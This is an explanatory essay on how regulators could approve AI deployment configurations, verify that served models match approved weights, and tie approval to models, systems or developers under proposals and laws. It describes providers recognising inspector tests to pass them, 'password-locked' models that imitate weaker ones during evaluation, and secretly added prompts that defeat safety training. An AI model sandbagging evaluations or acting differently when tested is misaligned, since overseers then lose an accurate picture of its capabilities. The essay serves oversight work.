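A regulator could approve every configuration before anyone uses it. Fable and Mythos show that a developer can define a small number of configurations, test them separately and decide who gets each one. A rule against unapproved prompts would also have covered both Grok incidents. Such a rule makes sense for a bot that replies in public all day under one set of instructions.

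Testing every configuration would be hopeless for everyone else. If a scaffold offers 20 optional tools, deployers can combine them in 1,048,576 ways, not counting differences in the prompt. Testing each combination for an hour would take about 120 years. Users also change the configuration whenever they add instructions or connect a new tool.

Sampling can reduce the number of configurations that need testing. If 300 randomly chosen configurations all pass, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all configurations would fail. But those failures might include the most popular product, and a deployer who wants a harmful configuration is unlikely to offer it for testing.

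A workable scheme would probably approve the configuration separately from the weights and fix only part of it. A regulator could approve filters, substitute models and an agent's permissions in advance, because they are few enough to list and often under one company's control. Deployers could write their own prompts within those limits, provided the regulator had tested the weights with many kinds of prompt, including bad ones. A hospital, or a network with millions of users, might need approval for its complete configuration. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends a similar division for benchmarks. It advises testers to try a model in several scaffolds if they want to learn about the model itself, and to treat the scaffold as part of the system if they want to assess the deployed combination.

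Such a scheme would also need a way to reopen old approvals. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by changing two settings, and a similar discovery could give an approved model abilities that nobody saw in testing.

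## Checking that a deployed system matches the approved one

An approval that fixes a model's weights, filters and permissions is useful only if somebody can tell whether the running service still has them. An aircraft inspector can open a panel and compare the parts with the drawings, but a person checking a chatbot usually sees only the text returned by a remote server and a model name that the operator could have typed in.

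### Comparing two samples of answers

The least demanding check uses nothing but ordinary answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated it as a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for judging whether two collections of data could plausibly have come from the same source. It works roughly as follows:

1. The tester chooses some prompts. Gao and colleagues mainly used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, which the model had to continue.
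2. The tester collects ten answers to each prompt from a trusted copy of the weights and ten from the service, with the same settings.
3. For any two answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which they have the same character.
4. The program adds the average similarity within the trusted sample to the average similarity within the service's sample, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two samples. The result should be close to zero if both came from the same model.
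5. To find out how large a result luck could produce, the program can mix all the answers together, deal them into two random piles and repeat the calculation many times. If fewer than 1% of the random deals give a result as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the systems differ.

Suppose the trusted copy writes "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", while the service writes "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". If we compare words instead of characters, the two answers from each source match in two positions, and answers from different sources match in half a position on average. Adding the two within-source counts and subtracting twice the average between sources gives 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. The other two ways to split the four answers into pairs give 0 and −3, so the real split gives the largest result. But even if the sources didn't differ, that would happen by chance one time in three, so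 a real test needs hundreds of answers.

In simulations with 250 answers from each source, the test detected quantized or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognize its own model's text.) These simulations compared tokens. The test detected differences less often when it compared characters, which is what most services return.

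Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints from nine providers serving four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted an endpoint if it matched Meta's released weights at either full or 16-bit precision, and 11 of the 31 matched neither. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, fewer than one mismatch would be expected by chance. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of one model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did.

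Only two of the nine providers had disclosed changes that could affect outputs. One of them, Together AI, said that it quantized models, yet it passed every test. Either its quantization changed the outputs very little or the test wasn't sensitive enough to detect the change. Liang co-founded Together AI, though he and his colleagues say they didn't share the work with any provider before publishing it.

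### Ranking one answer among many

A provider might notice a tester who sends the same unusual prompt ten times. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt only once and taking the prompts from real conversations. For each prompt, the tester generates 100 answers with a trusted copy of the weights. A program scores every answer by how unlikely the trusted copy is to produce its words, then finds where the service's answer ranks among the 100.

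If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Over 100 prompts, about ten answers should fall in each tenth of the ranking. If the answers bunch at one end, the models probably differ.

Zhu and colleagues also allowed for a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper version. The figures below are the test's power averaged over every possible share of requests sent to that version, from none to all.

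| Model | 4-bit, rank-based test | 4-bit, Model Equality Testing | 8-bit, rank-based test | 8-bit, Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Both tests had a false-alarm rate of 5%, so raising the alarm at random 5% of the time would score 0.05. The rank-based test did no better than random guessing on 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. That may not matter much if an 8-bit version behaves almost identically to the original, but a regulator couldn't use this test to enforce a rule against 8-bit versions.

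Changes to the system prompt were much easier to detect. When Zhu and colleagues secretly added instructions designed to defeat a model's safety training, the rank-based test scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Running the test that night could probably have caught a change as drastic as Grok's.

The tests can also flag trivial differences. One provider's version of Mistral dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position, and Model Equality Testing flagged it every time. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the test flagged it 21% of the time.

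### Different, but not necessarily worse

A more recent method is even cheaper. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 prompts that ask a model to choose a digit at random, sometimes with stated odds, and repeats each prompt 50 times. A trusted service reports the probability it gives to each digit. If the trusted service gives 7 a probability of 60%, a matching service should answer 7 about 30 times out of 50. All 600 requests cost about a third of a cent at DeepSeek's August 2026 prices.

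Wu and colleagues used this method to test seven services offering DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek's own service scored −0.0007, where zero means no difference. All six services from other companies differed significantly, with scores from 0.12 to 0.57. The researchers didn't measure the method's power on versions they knew to be 8-bit or 4-bit, and they warn that a score can't identify the precision. DeepInfra, the only provider that declared 8-bit precision, had the lowest score of the six.

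The scores were also a poor guide to how well the services worked. Alibaba's Aliyun had the largest difference but completed 45 of 89 tasks on a test of computer work, compared with 48 for DeepSeek's own service. Another service with a significant difference completed 53. DigitalOcean completed only 33 despite a fairly small difference, and 47 of its 56 failures were timeouts, which may have had nothing to do with the model.

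A low average can also hide occasional bad runs. Wu and colleagues therefore collected 20 passages of 500 tokens from each service and measured how improbable each one was under the trusted model. DigitalOcean had the most extreme passage. StreamLake had the smallest typical deviation but the second most extreme passage, so a few short tests could easily have made it look like the best match.

### Replaying an answer token by token

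If the inspector has the weights, recomputing an answer gives much stronger evidence than comparing samples. But rounding can make two runs of the approved model give different answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) solves this by checking each token separately.

Many engines choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. In the Token-DiFR method, the provider and the inspector use the same seed, so they get the same random numbers. The inspector feeds the prompt and the provider's complete answer into a trusted copy of the model. At each position, the inspector calculates which token the trusted copy would produce after the provider's earlier tokens, so one mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons. Checking an answer this way is faster than generating it, because the model can process all the positions at once.

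If the trusted copy and the provider choose the same token, the score at that position is zero. Otherwise, the score is the trusted copy's highest total minus its total for the provider's token. Suppose the totals are 21.40 for "Queens" and 21.38 for "New". A provider that wrote "New" gets a score of 0.02, which rounding could explain. A score of 3 would be much more suspicious. The inspector caps extreme scores, averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the range from honest runs.

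More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs, so an inspector usually needs hundreds of tokens to find a problem. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. Each figure is the chance that a batch of tokens from an altered system has a higher average than a batch from an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
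|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

Karvonen and colleagues say that a few thousand tokens are also enough to detect the kind of 8-bit quantization that the rank-based test missed. When the inspector used the same hardware and software as the provider, it could detect even the small temperature change with a few thousand tokens.

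The method depends on someone deciding which differences are acceptable. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a different but legitimate inference engine deviated from the reference about as much as an 8-bit cache did. The researchers left that engine out of their main comparison, but a regulator could reasonably have accepted both.

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five providers of Llama 3.1 8B, replaying about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq was close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow was close to the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference. The researchers caution that a large difference is evidence of a different specification and doesn't show that the model is worse. That may be enough for a conformity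 inspection, since an aircraft with an unapproved part doesn't conform even if the part is good.

The auditors set the temperature to zero, which makes the seed unnecessary, so they could run this audit without the providers' help. A dishonest provider could pass it by using the correct weights only for requests at temperature zero. To check ordinary answers, inspectors would need providers to accept a seed and reveal how their systems choose tokens.

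### A developer checks its vendors

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, publishes the models' weights and tests the companies that serve them. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported strange benchmark scores. Many of the problems came from vendors or users choosing the wrong sampling settings, but Moonshot also found widespread differences between its own service and those of other companies.

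The Kimi Vendor Verifier first checks that a vendor enforces the right settings, then runs tests that each target a likely fault. For example, long mathematics problems can reveal errors in the KV cache that short questions miss. Running the whole set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

One test covers tool calls, which are a model's requests to its scaffold. EvalScope's *k2 verifier*, one implementation of this test, replays Moonshot's prompts and checks whether the vendor's service calls a tool on the same prompts as the official service. Suppose the official service calls a tool on 500 prompts and the vendor's calls one on 450, including 400 of the same prompts. The score, called F1, is twice the number of shared prompts divided by the sum of the two services' counts, or 800 / (500 + 450) = 84%. A second measure checks whether each call has the right format, since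 a scaffold may not be able to use a request with a missing field.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports significant differences in tool calls between vendors. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some vendors had only 61% to 72% similarity to the reference. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* says Moonshot's own service made thousands of calls with no formatting errors. Moonshot sells access to Kimi and benefits if competitors look unreliable, but anyone can rerun the published tests. Tool-call results matter for safety because an agent may take many steps, and a vendor's model could seem fine in ordinary conversation but fail as an agent.

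### Services that recognize the inspector

A provider that can recognize a test can pass it by running a faithful copy of the approved model, then serve everyone else a cheaper one. Volkswagen did much the same with diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests. Wu and colleagues point out that if the test prompts are public, the provider only needs a list of them to recognize the test. Secret prompts help until somebody leaks them or the provider works out what they have in common.

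The rank-based test is harder to recognize because its prompts resemble ordinary traffic, but Zhu and colleagues haven't tried it against a provider that knows exactly how it works. An inspector could also replay a random selection of real conversations with Token-DiFR. That would require the seeds and either users' permission or strong privacy protections.

### Signed files and measured machines

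Another approach is to collect evidence about the machine itself. The first step is to sign the model. The developer lists the hash of every file and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the list came from the developer and that their files match it. A hash alone shows only that two files are the same. Neither a hash nor a signature shows which file a server is using.

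Confidential computing can help with that. A processor with this feature encrypts the memory of a protected program so that the machine's owner can't easily read or alter it. Some GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100, can join the protected area. A check would go roughly like this:

1. As the machine starts, the hardware records hashes of the software it loads. Engineers call these measurements.
2. The inspector sends the machine a random number.
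3. The hardware signs the measurements and that number with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Because the number is new, the operator can't reuse an old report.
4. The inspector checks the signature and compares the measurements with an approved list.

This signed report is an attestation. Inspectors of voting machines worry that a machine's own software could report a false hash, and attestation reduces that risk because the hardware makes the report. The report doesn't automatically cover the weights, so the approved software must hash them as it loads them, and either refuse a file whose hash isn't on the list or add the hash to the report.

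Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, checks the server software for every request. Apple puts the measurements of each software release in a public log that it can add to but can't secretly rewrite. Before sending a request, the device checks the servers' attestations against the log, then encrypts the request so that only servers running listed software can read it. Outside researchers can examine the released software. Apple built the system to protect privacy, but a regulator could use a similar log for approved AI systems. A provider would then have trouble showing inspectors the approved version while running a different one for users, because users' devices wouldn't send requests to servers running unlisted software.

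Attestation relies on the chip's key staying secret. Researchers have extracted such keys from some processors by attaching equipment to the memory, and the company under inspection often owns the building where the machines are. A cryptographic proof that the server calculated correctly would avoid relying on hardware, but it is far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one step of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

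Even a perfect attestation shows only which software is running. Every server running the sycophantic GPT-4o could have produced a valid one. So could Anthropic's servers with the compiler bug, if the approved list included the faulty software, or a server with a chip that makes occasional arithmetic errors. Testing the outputs might catch the compiler bug and the chip errors, so it makes sense to use both kinds of check.

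### Choosing a method

| Method | What the inspector needs | Size of one check | Reported errors | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Answers from both systems | 200 to 250 requests, under $1 | Missed altered models in about 23% of simulated trials | Small changes, and providers that recognize the test |
| Rank-based test | The weights | 100 requests and 10,000 local answers | Little or no power against 8-bit versions | Small changes |
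| Ventor-QTest, digit test | A trusted service that reveals probabilities | 600 one-token requests, about $0.003 | No false alarm on the official service | Faults in tool use or long tasks |
| Token-DiFR | The weights, plus seeds above temperature zero | Hundreds to thousands of tokens | Almost none for 4-bit weights after 300 tokens | Changes smaller than the tolerance |
| Kimi Vendor Verifier | Results from the official service | About 15 hours on 16 GPUs | No stated error rate | Faults outside its tests |
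| Attestation | Suitable hardware and the operator's cooperation | One signed report per machine | Fails if somebody steals a key | Approved software that is unsafe, and faulty chips |

Frequent checks need a very low false-alarm rate. If an operator tests 1,000 servers every day with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it will get about ten false alarms a day. Repeating the test on the flagged servers with new prompts would reduce that to about one every ten days, as long as the two tests' errors are independent.

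Most of these methods also need a reference, which outsiders don't have if the developer keeps its weights private. The developer can still check its own servers and any other company that hosts the model. A regulator could ask for access to a trusted server, or save several thousand answers when it approves the system. Gao and colleagues' test needs only samples, so the regulator could use it to compare the service's current answers with the saved ones. This would reveal a change but not whether the original answers came from the weights the developer said it was using. The regulator should also use each stored prompt only once, because the provider will have seen it after that.

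These server checks don't cover a scaffold that a customer runs elsewhere, and the provider can't attest to software on its customers' computers. A bank and a school could call the same attested endpoint even though the bank's scaffold can send payments and the school's can only use a calculator. Each customer would need its own record, at least if its scaffold could do serious damage.

### What a record for one endpoint would contain

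Wu and colleagues define a provider's claim about a model as its family, version, precision, serving settings and interface. A certificate for one endpoint would need those, along with the parts of the deployed system that the definition doesn't list separately. It might look like this:

| Entry | What the operator would record | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Operator, address, hosting locations, dates covered and the approval relied on | Company records and a test request |
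| Weights | Signed hashes of the files in use, including any quantized version | Attestation or replay |
| Number formats | Precision of the weights, activations and KV cache | Software settings and replay |
| Serving stack | Chip types, engine version, chat template, tokenizer and sampling settings | Attestation and test prompts |
| System prompt | Current text or its hash, and who may change it | Change log and output tests |
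| Safety filters | Versions, thresholds and any substitute models | Requests that should trigger them |
| Scaffold | Tools, permissions and limits, or a statement that customers supply their own | Trial tasks in a test environment |
| Test results | Date, method, tolerance, result and share of machines tested | Repeating a sample of the tests |
| Changes and faults | What changed, when, on which machines and who approved it | Comparison with server logs |

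The operator would have to update some entries automatically, because nobody could keep a paper record of a service that moves requests between thousands of machines. The operator could group machines with identical configurations and record each group once, with separate health checks for individual chips. Some entries should stay private, since a published list of filter thresholds would help people get around the filters.

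The record would be most useful when something goes wrong. Anthropic's 2025 faults, for example, affected only certain kinds of server. An inspector who could match the times of users' complaints with chip types, settings and recent changes would know which machines to test first.

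## What AI laws and licensing proposals attach approval to

A record like this can show that something has changed, but a separate rule must determine whether the change requires a new assessment. That rule depends on what the regulator originally assessed. *Certified Safe* proposes approving a model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes certifying the company that develops it. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems built from them. In California, SB 53 requires developers to publish reports on their models, and SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for auditors. Senator Maria Cantwell published an outline for a federal scheme on October 7, 2026.

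| Scheme | What it assesses | What triggers a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* (proposal) | A model in a stated deployment environment | Fine-tuning, a change of environment, and periodic evaluations |
| Ball (proposal) | A developer | A yearly audit |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An AI system with a stated purpose | A "substantial modification" |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, most capable models | A model and its developer's handling of the risks | A material change in the model's abilities, use or risks, and the passage of time |
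| California SB 53 | A model, through the developer's own report | A new or "substantially modified" version |
| California SB 813 | A developer's internal controls, if it volunteers for an audit | None stated |
| Cantwell's outline | A developer's compliance with federal safeguards | The release of a covered model, with continuous testing |

### A model approved for one setting

*Certified Safe* says the focus of regulation should be "precisely the model itself", leaving out the systems that companies build on it. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee any model whose developer planned to train it with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The requirements for a model could include special conditions for its unusual features, like the 32 that applied to the Airbus A380. For example, if early tests suggested that a model could browse the internet by itself, the regulator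 could require it to obey websites' instructions to automated visitors.

The proposal focuses on the model but ties each approval to a deployment environment. A model that only a lab's trusted employees could use might face fewer requirements about bias than one open to the public. The deployment card could also require outside monitoring, shutdown procedures and security measures, and any deployment the card didn't authorize would be illegal. The card works much like an aircraft's operating limitations. A developer whose model failed a requirement could change the model and repeat a large, representative sample of the earlier tests, or seek approval for a narrower environment where the requirement didn't apply.

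The proposal also borrows from production certification by having the regulator certify data centers that train or run covered models. It could do this case by case or in advance for models up to a certain security level, which would depend on how well-resourced an attacker the center could keep out. Inspectors would therefore mainly check whether somebody could steal the weights, whereas the FAA's factory inspectors check whether the copies will match the design. A data center could reach the highest security level and still run faulty serving software, as Anthropic did in 2025.

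The certificate wouldn't need regular renewal. A developer that planned to fine-tune a deployed model to fix a safety problem would notify the regulator. If the change was significant enough, testers would repeat a sample of the evaluations while the model stayed in service. The proposal deals with new scaffolds through periodic tests that use the best available methods of bringing out a model's abilities. These tests would probably have revealed the two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, but only at the next round.

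### Deploying something other than the approved model

A developer could get approval for one model and then serve another. *Certified Safe* calls this "model substitution" and rates it a "deep" challenge, meaning approval regulation can't succeed without significant further work on it.

A developer could start deceiving the regulator before approval. Researchers have shown that a model can be "password-locked", so that it imitates a less capable model unless the prompt contains a password. The regulator could then test the same file that the developer later deployed and still underestimate the model's capabilities. Comparing hashes wouldn't reveal the deception, because they would match.

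As one defense, the proposal suggests using hardware to help verify which data and how much computing a developer used in training. It also suggests giving models identification numbers, as medical devices have, but says these may not stop a dishonest developer. Another suggestion is for the law to protect and reward employees who report violations. A Volkswagen employee defied supervisors' instructions and told regulators about the software that cheated on emissions tests. Such reports may be especially important if a developer secretly copies a model for its own engineers, because outsiders would have no service to test.

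*Certified Safe* also argues that having to train the substitute provides some protection, because large training runs are hard to hide. This is a reasonable defense against a separately trained model. But quantizing or lightly fine-tuning the approved model takes very little computing, and turning off its safety filter takes none. Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to make these changes, so such changes are probably more likely than a fraud involving a second large model.

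### Certifying the developer

Ball gives three main reasons for regulating the company instead of the model. Developers already update their models' weights almost weekly, so a regulator would constantly have to decide whether it was still looking at the same model. Definitions based on the computing used in training also become outdated, and many would have missed the first reasoning models, which were among the most capable at the time. And if future models keep learning after deployment, there may be no fixed set of weights to approve. Certifying the company could cover its research practices, its security and all its models, including those that only its employees use.

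Under one proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies, which would write standards and certify developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The body that certified a developer would audit it once a year and could withdraw its protection if it broke the rules.

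Approving a company's release procedure is fairly close to granting a production certificate, and it suits changes that are too frequent for a regulator to examine, such as new releases of a coding scaffold. An auditor could check that the company tests each release, records who approved it and can reverse it. The auditor would also need to check whether employees can bypass the procedure, as someone at xAI did when they changed Grok's instructions.

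The missing bolts on the Alaska Airlines 737 are a reason for caution, because Boeing also had an approved production system. More fundamentally, a production certificate covers a company's ability to copy a design, and the FAA examines the design separately. Ball expects the private bodies to develop tests for models as well as standards for companies, so they could examine each model too. But the proposal doesn't require a new examination whenever a model changes, and yearly audits are infrequent for an industry in which OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o and withdrew it within a week.

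Competition between private bodies could also lead developers to choose the most lenient one. Under Ball's proposal, if a model from one developer caused a major harm, the commission could revoke the license of the lax body that developer had chosen, and every developer using that body would lose its protection. This gives developers a reason to avoid lax bodies, but it could also make the commission reluctant to act, since well-run companies would be penalized too. Ball accepts that revocation is a blunt penalty and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

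Certifying the leading developers also does little about the companies that use their models. A bank that writes its own system prompt isn't a frontier developer, and neither is a hosting company that serves someone else's published weights at 4-bit precision. Ball acknowledges that people with access to a model's weights can remove its safeguards, often with very little computing power.

### Models and systems in EU law

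The EU's AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models from AI systems. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The act's most detailed assessment rules, which don't apply yet, cover "high-risk" systems, including many that screen job applicants.

A high-risk system will need a new assessment after a substantial modification. This means a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the act or alters its intended purpose. Like the FAA's definition of a major change, this definition depends on the change's effect. A new system prompt telling a recruitment tool to penalize gaps in employment could count, but one that changed only the tool's greeting wouldn't. A new number format, filter or scaffold could also count. If a company other than the provider makes a substantial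 modification, it takes on the provider's duties.

If a system continues to learn after it goes on the market, changes that the provider specified and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment. This makes sense for predictable changes, but how well it works depends largely on how precisely the provider describes them.

Other EU product laws often divide approval much as aviation does. In a type examination, an independent body examines the design and a specimen of the product. The manufacturer then follows a second procedure for production. In one version, the body audits the factory's quality system. In another, it checks finished products against the approved type, either individually or by sampling.

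For the high-risk uses that the AI Act itself lists, most providers will check their own quality system, technical documents and development process. For some biometric systems, an independent body will assess the quality system and the documents. Neither procedure has a separate stage for comparing copies with an approved specimen. AI in a medical device generally goes through the procedure for that device, so type examination and production checks can still apply.

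General-purpose models don't need approval before release, but their providers have duties such as keeping technical documentation. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the rule of thumb is that a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25.

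A threshold like this is easy to apply and spares small companies a lot of paperwork. But it measures the size of a change rather than its effect. Harmful fine-tuning may need only a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original model, and quantization or a new prompt would fall even further below the threshold.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice focuses more on effects. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to give the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to think the explanation no longer holds, for example because further training, new tools or more computing at run time have materially changed what the model can do. Changes in how people use the model or build it into other systems can also require an update. Signatories normally update the reports on their most capable models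 at least every six months as well. The code could therefore cover an important new scaffold even if the weights stayed the same, as long as the developer recognized its importance.

### California's two laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires disclosure rather than approval. According to GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes operations the developer uses for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. So if a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the law covers the model. Counting this later training partly answers Ball's objection that such thresholds miss reasoning models.

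The developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

SB 53's main definitions don't specify what counts as "substantially modified". Large developers must instead explain how they decide in a safety framework, which they have to publish, follow and review at least once a year. One company could treat a weaker safety filter as a substantial modification, while another counted only changes to the weights. The FAA's rules, by contrast, give every manufacturer the same definition of a minor change.

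The law seems to leave out most companies that modify somebody else's model. To count as a frontier developer, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company that fine-tunes a published frontier model with a few chips would use far less.

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries could reveal problems that a rule based only on public releases would miss.

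SB 813, signed on September 9, 2026, is about auditors. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to work out how it will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The companies they assess may pay them, but payment can't depend on the result. No company has to hire one. The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, says the law takes effect on January 1 and describes the scheme as voluntary.

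The object of approval changed as the bill moved through the legislature. The version summarized in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) gave civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model or application that a private body had certified. Under that version, it would have mattered a great deal whether a changed model still counted as the certified one, because the company might have had to prove in court that the immunity still applied. A later version, described in an analysis from the California Assembly, defined an audit mainly as a check on whether the AI system or model itself complied with state law.

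The final law defines an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply. That is closer to certifying the developer, though the designated organizations can also assess models and systems directly. The law no longer includes the immunity, and a court can treat an audit only as relevant evidence. The bill is linked to Ball's proposal through the organization Fathom. *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), from the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, names Fathom as the bill's source, and Ball was a fellow there when he published his paper. But the paper represents only his own views, and the enacted law does much less than he proposed.

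### A federal outline

Cantwell's outline calls for assessing several different things. MeriTalk reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would write standards for AI systems capable of causing catastrophic harm. Independent auditors would check that developers met federal safeguards before releasing covered models, and government and independent experts would test continuously.

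Continuous testing could detect a changed prompt or filter without anyone first having to decide that the change was substantial. But testers would need access to the version the public uses, because testing only the weights would miss the change. The outline is also far from becoming law, since senators left Washington for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package.

### Four changes and the rules that would cover them

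Small differences in these definitions determine whether a company could change part of a deployed system without a new assessment.

| Change | Rule most likely to require a new look | Rule likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | EU high-risk rules, if the change makes the system too inaccurate | The EU's one-third threshold, because quantization needs little computing |
| System prompt | EU high-risk rules, if the prompt affects compliance or changes the purpose | SB 53, unless the developer counts prompts as modifications |
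| Safety filter | *Certified Safe*, if the deployment card requires the filter | The EU's one-third threshold, because the weights don't change |
| Scaffold | The Code of Practice, if new tools materially change the model's abilities | SB 53, unless the developer counts scaffolds as modifications |

The rules based on effects cover the most kinds of change, but someone has to measure the effect to know whether the rule applies. This is usually the company making the change, which may prefer to find no effect. Rules based on computing or new weights are easier to enforce but miss more changes. A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring a short, standard test after every change to the filters or number format, and a full assessment only if the results differed from earlier ones by more than an agreed amount.

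Published weights remain a problem because people can modify them without telling anyone. *Certified Safe* sensibly proposes dealing with this before release, by testing each model with the methods available in its planned deployment environment. If a developer wanted to publish the weights, the testers should therefore consider fine-tuning the model to bring out dangerous behavior. The regulator wouldn't have to detect every later modification, but it would have to judge the model partly by what other people could turn it into.
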